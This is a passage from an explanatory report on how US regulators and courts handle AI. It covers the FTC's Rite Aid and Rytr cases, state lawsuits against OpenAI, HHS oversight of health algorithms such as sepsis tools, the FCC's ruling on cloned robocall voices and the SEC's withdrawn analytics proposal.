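To show substantial injury, the FTC described what employees did after false alerts. They followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of other people and kept them from buying medicine. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched with an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm is usually not enough, so the searches, missed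 purchases and risk of wrongful arrest probably mattered more to the legal argument than the humiliation.

Customers could not reasonably avoid the injury because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. Even a customer who knew about the cameras could not have known that her face resembled a picture taken in another city.

The FTC addressed the benefits in one sentence, stating that they did not outweigh the harms, and did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented. This is the least developed part of the complaint, but the omission matters less than it might seem because Rite Aid could have kept any benefit and still taken cheap precautions. Asking a vendor for test results costs almost nothing, and removing images that kept producing false matches would have made the system more useful for catching thieves.

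The FTC also alleged that some groups were harmed more than others. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mostly Black and Asian areas, and alerts for women, were more likely to have low confidence scores. Because a false accusation injures a customer of any race, the FTC did not need to prove discrimination and could avoid the disputed question of whether unequal effects alone can violate section 5.

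Rite Aid settled but said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023). Because of the settlement, no judge ruled on whether the FTC had applied the unfairness test correctly.

### Deleting data and models

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If the company uses another automated biometric system to track customers or flag them as security risks, it must adopt safeguards, tell customers about the system, and investigate their complaints. It must stop using the system if it cannot control the risks.

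The FTC also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct other companies holding them to do the same. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* lists models among the things to delete. The FTC had used this remedy before, for example in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures.

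Deleting a model prevents a company from profiting from data it should not have had. After the company erases the data, a trained model still has the patterns it learned from the data, so an order covering only the data would leave the company with most of what it wanted. The threat of losing a product may also deter companies more than a modest fine.

This remedy suits a face-matching system built from one collection of pictures better than it suits a large language model trained on trillions of words. If 0.1% of those words came from an unlawful source, the developer would have no reliable way to remove only their influence and would have to retrain the model without them, which could cost far more than the harm they caused. A court could instead require the developer to delete the data and exclude them from future models, but the existing model would keep whatever it had learned from them.

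### Rytr and tools with many uses

Unlike Rite Aid, which used its software on its own customers, Rytr LLC sold a generative AI writing service to subscribers, who decided what to do with the text. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of breaking section 5 with a feature that wrote reviews and testimonials. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them.

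The FTC relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that gives others the means to deceive the public can itself violate section 5. It also alleged that offering the feature was unfair. Rytr settled, and on December 16, 2024 the FTC finalized an order that banned the company from selling any service for generating reviews. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

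Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and seek to change any that placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In its first action under the plan, the FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, Inside Privacy reported in *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC listed situations in which courts and the agency had accepted the theory. A supplier can be liable if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to violate section 5. The FTC concluded that Rytr fit none of these situations. The company had written no deceptive marketing for its subscribers, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit.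 The 2024 complaint had not alleged that anyone published a fake review, or that Rytr knew of one.

The unfairness charge failed for a similar reason. Without a published review, the FTC could not identify an injured consumer. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be equally liable under the theory.

The comparison with pencils is only partly fair. A pencil maker cannot see what its customers write, but Rytr could see from its records who was generating reviews and how many. Nobody has bought and tried tens of thousands of products, so accounts generating that many reviews gave Rytr some reason to suspect fraud. The FTC could have tried to trace those reviews to shopping sites and then charged Rytr with continuing to serve the accounts responsible. That case would have been stronger and would have supported a narrower order than a ban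 on the whole feature.

Developer liability is harder to decide when a product has many uses. A general-purpose chatbot will write a fake review as readily as Rytr's feature, but it will also write letters, recipes and computer code. If supplying the means to write fake reviews were enough to violate section 5, every chatbot developer would be in violation. But if the FTC must show that a developer had reason to know about a particular customer's fraud, most developers will escape liability for most misuse, though the customers who post the reviews would still be liable.

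### One company at a time

The FTC could in principle deal with such questions by writing rules, and it adopted one against fake reviews in August 2024. The rule covers people who write, sell or buy fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. But rules under section 5 are slow to make because Congress requires steps beyond ordinary notice and comment. The FTC must publish an advance notice, show that the practice is prevalent, analyze costs and benefits, and hold a hearing if interested parties ask for one.

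Congress added some of these steps after a political fight. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and the Washington Post's editors mocked the plan as the work of a "national nanny". Congress responded by reducing the agency's powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). In 2022 the FTC asked the public whether it needed rules on commercial surveillance, including discrimination by algorithms, but it had not proposed any by the time Chair Lina Khan left office in January 2025.

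The FTC therefore mostly brings cases against one company at a time, with limited penalties. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. If the company later violates an order or a specific rule, the fine can exceed $50,000 per violation. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2021, in AMG Capital Management v. FTC, that the agency's main power to seek court injunctions does not allow it to recover money for consumers.

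The FTC does not always seek a fine, even from a company it accuses of violating an earlier order. According to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had also violated a 2010 order about protecting personal information. The FTC's complaint asked for an injunction but no fine, probably because Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier.

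Section 6(b) of the act also lets the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone, by ordering companies to answer questions about their business. In September 2025 it used this power to open an inquiry into the effects of AI companion chatbots on children. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for harm to children. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* mentions the inquiry as a sign of coming federal enforcement. Such studies can take years. The FTC ordered social media companies to answer questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

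Enforcement against chatbots may also depend on how Ferguson reads section 5. Before he became chairman, he dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department. He called the complaint's use of section 5 wrong and contrary to the First Amendment. The FTC has not published the complaint.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to limit state regulation of AI. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and gave the FTC 90 days to explain when section 5 displaces state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The law firm ZwillGen notes that the order exempts child safety protections from its efforts to displace state law, and describes the order as a reversal of earlier FTC guidance, which had treated bias in algorithms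 as a legal risk for companies.

The order's main example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required measures against algorithmic discrimination. The administration argued that a developer might make its model less truthful to avoid unequal results, and thereby deceive users. Colorado has since replaced the law. The new version ties bias to existing civil rights laws, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

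Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*, gave the FTC's deadline for a policy statement as March 11. The FTC missed it and published a proposed statement on July 1, after a 2–0 vote. It took comments until July 31 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls the request for comments "curious", since a policy statement is not binding.

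In the proposal, the FTC reasoned that AI companies have led users to expect that their systems try to answer accurately. A company may therefore deceive users if it secretly steers answers toward a goal they did not ask for, such as an ideological one. Hallucinations, or false answers caused by technical limits, would not violate section 5, but a false claim about how often they happen might. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, though a line buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

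The same disclosure option weakens the argument for displacing state law. Suppose a state law makes a developer liable for discriminatory results, so the developer adjusts its software's rankings of job applicants to narrow a gap between men and women. If employers think the rankings reflect only predicted performance, the FTC could regard the undisclosed adjustment as deceptive. But if the developer clearly discloses the adjustment to employers, it complies with both the state law and section 5.

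Federal law can displace state law without an explicit provision on either of two grounds: a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs Congress's purposes. Moriarty, who advised Khan at the FTC, argues that disclosure rules out the first ground and that courts have narrowed the second. The FTC (2026) claimed only that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation, without identifying a conflicting state law.

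Groups with different views of regulation criticized this part of the proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics, which often argues against new regulation, told the FTC that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaign for digital rights, argued that the proposal went beyond section 5 and could not displace state AI laws.

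The proposal may instead give future commissioners more power over AI companies. Moriarty observes that if a company implicitly promises that its chatbot will give accurate answers, it may also implicitly promise that the chatbot will recommend products without favoring paying advertisers, or that personal information will be used only for the purpose the user provided it for. A company that broke either promise without clearly disclosing it would be open to the same charge of deception.

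### State attorneys general

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many of these laws are so similar to section 5 that lawyers call them "little FTC Acts". Many let the state attorney general seek fines for a first violation, which makes them stronger than the federal law in some cases. Attorneys general do not need the FTC's agreement to use them.

The attorneys general began by sending letters. In August 2025, 44 of them urged technology companies to protect children who use chatbots and social media, and in December 42 demanded that 13 companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings, according to Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*.

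On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The state alleges that ChatGPT can facilitate violence and self-harm and that OpenAI misrepresented its safety (ConsumerAffairs, *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues*, 2026).

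Eleven days later, New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reported that the subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

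OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported the company's statement that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This average is weak evidence against the allegations, which concern vulnerable users. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and 5% spent 100, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

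For the deception claims, the states can use the harmful replies as evidence that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, without proving that each reply was itself unlawful. But a reasonable consumer may not take "safe" to mean that a chatbot never gives a bad answer. The outcome will probably depend largely on how often the harmful replies occurred, what OpenAI knew about them and what it told the public, so the internal warnings that Florida describes could be important evidence.

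The states want fines, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That demand fits consumer protection law poorly because courts usually tailor orders to the deception they find, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with how a company trains its next model.

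OpenAI has said it wants to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". A case against one company can still affect the rest. Levy reported that after Meta settled child safety claims by nearly every state for $18 billion in August 2026, it quickly urged competitors to adopt measures similar to those it had accepted.

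## Health algorithms under three agencies of one department

The FTC and state attorneys general usually act against a product after it has misled or hurt someone. In health care, three offices of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) have set requirements that apply earlier. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software is a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. The Office for Civil Rights enforces the ban on discrimination in health care that receives federal money. The three offices make rules in parallel, each under its own statute, although the FDA has explained its position in guidance rather than a binding rule.

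A sepsis warning tool can fall under all three agencies. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients treated late are more likely to die. The tool estimates each patient's risk from data such as temperature, heart rate, blood tests and age, and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold.

Hospitals have good reason to check such tools. Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital record systems, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021 that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts during 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. They can do that well only if they know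 how it was built.

| | FDA | ONC | Office for Civil Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as amended in 2016 | Public Health Service Act | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 |
| Who has the duty | Developer | Vendor of a certified record system | Hospitals, insurers and others that take federal health money |
| When it covers a sepsis tool | The tool is a medical device | The vendor supplies the tool as part of its system | The hospital uses the tool in patient care |
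| What it requires | Evidence that the tool is safe and effective | Disclosure of 31 facts, and risk management | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination |
| Status in early December 2026 | Guidance revised on January 6, 2026 | Ends on December 28, 2026 | In force |

### When software is a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. In simplified form, they are:

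1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

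Whether the sepsis tool meets the first criterion depends on its data. It probably does if it uses a temperature that a nurse typed into the record, but it does not if it analyzes the continuous trace from a heart monitor. Repeated readings of the same vital sign are harder to classify because the meaning of "pattern" remains unclear, as National Law Review noted in January 2026. The tool easily meets the second criterion.

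The third criterion caused the most trouble. In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA read it to exclude software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, or that supports urgent decisions. The agency was worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, which is more dangerous when there is no time to check. Its examples of devices included software that raises an alarm when it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis.

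The statute mentions neither urgency nor the number of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the law and was holding back useful products. McCarty's *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (2026) says the 2022 guidance "set a dismal record for pushback".

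The FDA replaced it on January 6, 2026. The new version keeps the four criteria but is less strict about software that gives a single answer. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* explains that the FDA will use enforcement discretion when software gives one clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria. Under enforcement discretion, the FDA still regards the product as a device but does not intend to act against it. This gives developers no lasting protection, because the agency can change its policy without notice and comment.

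The change probably doesn't exempt a sepsis alarm from FDA oversight. Time-critical use can still bring software under that oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The fourth criterion also requires that professionals be able to review the basis for an alert, which a nurse with minutes to respond can hardly do. A daily list of patients at higher risk of infection, with the reasons for each, has a better chance of avoiding oversight. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their families instead of professionals is generally a device, according to the training provider CITI Program.

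If the alarm is a device, its developer normally needs FDA authorization before selling it. In April 2024 the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to pass its review. Epic's model had reached hundreds of hospitals without such review, so widespread use does not show that a sepsis tool has passed FDA review.

The FDA issued the 2026 version of the guidance without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of that size. They also note that the guidance never mentions artificial intelligence, although FDA commissioner Martin Makary presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Since courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, a developer could still ask a judge whether the law supports any test of urgency.

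### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

ONC's certification program is voluntary, but hospitals need certified record systems to take part in some Medicare programs, so vendors that want hospital customers have little choice but to certify their products. In January 2024 ONC (2024) published the HTI-1 rule, which replaced the program's older requirements for decision support. The rule covers predictive tools, such as sepsis models, that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation.

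The vendor of a certified system had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the developer, funding source, output, intended use, unsuitable uses, and training and testing data. Other attributes covered the tool's performance, known risks and maintenance. Users had to be able to access a plain-language description from within the record system. The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks. These duties began on January 1, 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023).

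The label for a hypothetical sepsis tool might show that the developer used records from four large city hospitals, excluded children and maternity patients, and tested the model on adults in general wards. A rural hospital with mostly elderly patients could see that it should run its own test before using the tool. If the label listed age and sex among the inputs, the hospital's civil rights staff would know they had to review the tool.

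ONC required vendors to disclose information about their tools but did not require the tools to be accurate. A vendor could have kept its certification with a tool that was wrong on 88% of its alerts, provided the label was complete. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the requirement also applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software. If the hospital bought the same sepsis model separately from another company, ONC did not require a label.

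Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reported that vendors objected to the amount of work and the tight deadlines. ONC gave way on at least one point, dropping from the final rule a proposed requirement that record systems clearly show when information from another company was unavailable. This spared vendors from policing their suppliers but made it harder for a hospital to tell whether information was missing or the hospital had failed to find it.

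### The hospital's duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024 HHS issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a category limited to tools that support clinical decisions. The category includes software as well as paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients, according to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

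Section 92.210 of the rule contains a general ban on discrimination and two continuing duties. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses that take account of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Using such a trait isn't unlawful in itself. Doctors have good reasons, for example, to consider age when judging how dangerous an infection is.

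Suppose a hospital reviews last year's sepsis cases and finds that its tool gave a timely alert for 240 of 400 white patients (60%) but only 80 of 200 Black patients (40%). The tool doesn't use race. Doctors may have ordered fewer blood tests for Black patients, giving the tool less data. The hospital could lower the alert threshold for everyone, which would cause more false alarms, or order the same tests for every patient with signs of infection.

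The tool is on this hospital's review list only because it uses age. The hospital would have no duty to search for a version that used neither age nor any of the other listed traits, even if that version produced the same gap, though the general ban would still apply. Checking a tool's inputs is a practical first step for a hospital, but it is a poor way to identify which tools treat patients unequally.

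HHS said that, in judging whether a hospital had made "reasonable efforts," it would consider, among other things, the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, and what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. How far a hospital must go to correct an unintended disparity may also depend on the status of disparate impact, which federal agencies have been abandoning in other fields.

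The two duties took effect on May 1, 2025, when the new administration's plans were already uncertain. The American College of Radiology told its members that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganized the department, which made its enforcement intentions less clear. In Tennessee v. Kennedy, a case about the 2024 rule's gender identity provisions, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule on October 22, 2025. HHS (2026) confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the rule's other provisions, which include section 92.210, remain in force. HHS does not appear to have announced any penalty under that section.

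### How the three sets of requirements fit together

The offices wrote their requirements separately, but the 2024 rules were partly designed to work together. HHS called the section 1557 rule one of the key pillars of its response to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in a text reproduced in The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. HHS also wrote in the rule that a hospital with reason to think a tool uses a protected trait should consult public sources or ask the developer. For many tools, ONC's label would have given the hospital that information, and vendors had to supply the label four months before the hospital's duty began.

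The FDA's fourth criterion similarly requires a developer that wants to avoid device review to let clinicians see the basis for each recommendation. The FDA has advised developers to describe a tool's logic, data and test results in plain language, and much of that material also belongs on ONC's label. The developer could prepare it once for both purposes, although no rule required the two offices to accept the same document.

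If a tool is a device, hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer about deaths it may have caused. They must also report serious injuries, usually to the manufacturer. No such duty applies to tools outside device review, so a hospital that discovers its sepsis model misses two thirds of cases can keep the finding to itself, and the next hospital has to discover the problem on its own.

There is little evidence about how well the arrangement worked. No published study appears to have measured whether vendors filled in the labels properly or whether hospitals used them. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from their record vendors. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. The survey predates both 2024 rules, so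 it shows how much room there was for improvement but not whether the rules led to any.

*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook, credits the disclosure rule with leading several large academic hospitals to adopt the label format for their own AI tools. The appendix suggests that hospitals had to produce the 31 attributes for models they built themselves. This is doubtful, since the duty fell on vendors of certified systems. But the mistaken belief may have done some good by giving hospitals a reason to document tools that nobody else was checking.

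When HHS asked for advice on AI, respondents from the health sector wanted a strategy coordinated across agencies and help evaluating tools, department leaders reported in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). All three offices answer to the same Secretary, so HHS can give hospitals one set of instructions without a new law.

### Removing the disclosure duty

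On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed in HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) to remove the labels. The FDA loosened its guidance eight days later. Both steps followed the White House's policy of reducing regulation, which ONC cited along with a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Following the same policy did not mean that either agency had planned for the oversight the other was giving up.

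ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. ONC eliminated 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to eliminate 34 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It also dropped the labels. Vendors will no longer have to disclose source attributes, manage each tool's risks, or keep the disclosures and risk management up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on December 28, except for a few provisions that take effect on January 1, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

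According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons for the change were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and responsibility for the safety of algorithms lies with the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor the tools are the people who need the labels. That is a strong reply, because a doctor who never opens a label still benefits if a colleague read it before the hospital bought the tool.

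The cost argument is hard to judge from the published total because ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule and does not show what the labels cost. The estimate is the present value of savings of about $108 million a year, continuing indefinitely. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed ONC's adoption of a number of its recommendations but did not mention the labels.

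ONC's third reason is the weakest because neither of the other offices does what the label did. The effect depends on the kind of tool.

| Sepsis tool | FDA review | Vendor's label before December 28 | Vendor's label afterwards | Hospital's duty not to discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alarm supplied with the record system | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| Daily risk list with reasons, supplied with the record system | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes |
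| The same list, bought separately | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| Paper checklist | No | No | No | Yes |

The FDA can still demand evidence about the alarm. The daily list is affected most, because after December 28 no HHS rule will require anyone to tell the hospital how accurate it is. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT* describes the labels as narrow but among "the only existing federal transparency guardrails for healthcare AI". The section 1557 rule still applies to the hospital but generally not to the developer, which has the information. A hospital that asks and gets no answer can tell the Office for Civil Rights that it made a reasonable effort, but this doesn't protect the patient any better. The FTC or a state can still act against a vendor that advertises false accuracy figures, but a vendor can avoid that risk by publishing none.

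ONC also expects AI to spread through record systems. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC looks forward to "super intelligence (SI)-enabled" products that connect to patient records through newer technical standards. Hospitals will then probably get more of their tools from companies other than the record vendor, and the old disclosure rule would have missed many of these tools too. Extending the rule to cover them would have required record vendors to get information from suppliers they do not control, which they already had difficulty doing.

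Hospitals can use a contract in place of the label. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 facts in each purchase agreement and again whenever the vendor updates the model. Medicare's experience as a customer suggests what such contracts can achieve. In a six-state pilot called WISeR, AI companies help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, according to records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit.

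In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. They therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This doesn't prove that the AI was wrong about those requests, because a system that passes every doubtful case to a person will produce a similar figure. Medicare could measure the gap only because it kept records of both decisions.

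A large academic hospital can probably negotiate comparable terms and has statisticians to test a sepsis model on its own patients. A small rural hospital usually has neither advantage, and its record vendor may be the only company offering a tool that works with its system.

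## AI voices, trading apps and the limits set by courts

Any company, such as the developer of a sepsis tool, can ask a judge whether an old statute covers its software. Two agencies' attempts to apply old statutes to AI show what judges are likely to accept. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) concluded that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices, and that reading still stands. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed rules for nearly any technology that brokers and investment advisers use to influence investors, but it has since withdrawn the proposal.

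### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to stay home and "save your vote". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the message, which was made with voice-cloning software that imitates a person's speech from a recording.

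On February 8, 2024, twelve weeks after opening an inquiry into AI and robocalls, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how it reads the law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand, but Congress did not define "artificial". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) classifies a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking. A caller who uses one therefore needs consent, must say at the start who is responsible for the call, and in telemarketing must offer a way to opt out of future calls.

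The FCC's reading fits both the ordinary meaning of the words and the harm Congress had in mind. In 1991 Congress found that people regard automated calls as a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", so the FCC did not have to show that cloned voices deceive anyone. The FCC had taken a similar position in 2020 on soundboards, software that lets a live agent play recorded clips, and a federal appeals court had described an artificial voice in much the same way in 2023. Twenty-six state attorneys general supported the reading, and no commenter opposed it. Goodwin's *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024) told clients that the ruling clarified the law without expanding it.

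The act's wording also limits what the FCC can do. A swindler who speaks live through software that changes his voice is a harder case, because a person is speaking. A text message written by a chatbot has no voice, though one commissioner wrote that the act covers voice cloning in "telephone calls and texts". The ruling covers outgoing calls, so it does not apply when a customer phones her bank and a chatbot answers. The FCC also lets noncommercial callers, including political campaigns, make up to three automated calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent, so Kramer might not have needed consent for the landlines he called, even under the new ruling.

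The cases that followed relied on other rules and did not test whether a cloned voice is "artificial". In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which a 2009 law forbids when the caller intends to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the calls on the network, had agreed in August to pay $1 million for failing to verify the caller ID information. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

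The ruling matters more for ordinary telemarketing. People who receive unlawful robocalls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, so 10,000 calls could cost a company at least $5 million. State attorneys general can sue too, and 48 of them had signed a memorandum of understanding with the FCC to work together against robocalls.

### Predictive analytics and the trading app

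Many trading apps charge customers no commission. The apps earn money partly from trading firms that pay to receive customers' orders, so they earn more when customers trade more. An app's software can learn which messages make people trade.

Suppose a trading app can send 100,000 customers one of two notices. The first promotes stock options, which are risky bets on a share's price. It leads 4,000 customers to trade, earns the app $2 from each and costs each of them $15 on average. The second reminds customers to add to their savings and earns the app $1,000 in total. A model trained to maximize revenue will send the options notice, which earns the app $8,000 and costs its customers $60,000, even if nobody at the company chose that result.

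The SEC voted 3–2 on July 26, 2023, to propose rules against this kind of conflict. A firm would have had to check whether the technology it used with investors factored in the firm's own interests. If the technology put those interests ahead of the investors', the firm would have had to "eliminate or neutralize" the effect rather than just disclose the conflict. The app could have complied by removing its revenue from the model's objective.

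The proposal defined the technology so broadly that it reached well beyond trading apps. According to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, it covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process". The method had to predict, guide or direct investors' behavior or results, as much ordinary financial software does. An adviser's spreadsheet that projects a client's retirement savings could qualify, and the adviser would then have had to review it for conflicts.

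The SEC had a fairly strong claim to authority because it could point to an explicit power over conflicts of interest, whereas the FCC had to interpret an undefined word. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the SEC proposed the rules under both the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act added nearly identical provisions to both, directing the SEC to write rules, where appropriate, "prohibiting or restricting certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" that it considers contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors.

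Opponents objected mainly to the breadth of the definition and to the SEC's rejection of disclosure, long the usual remedy for conflicts in securities law. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". Critics also asked why a conflict that a human broker could disclose should need a stricter remedy when software was involved. The SEC answered that software can act on a conflict with many investors at once, in ways too complex for a notice to explain, which is a convincing reason in the case of the trading app but not the spreadsheet.

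The legal objection grew stronger in June 2024, when a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down separate SEC rules for advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds. The court held that the Dodd-Frank provision for advisers protects only retail customers, meaning ordinary individuals. The analytics proposal also covered advisers' dealings with investors in private funds, so that part would probably have failed in the same court.

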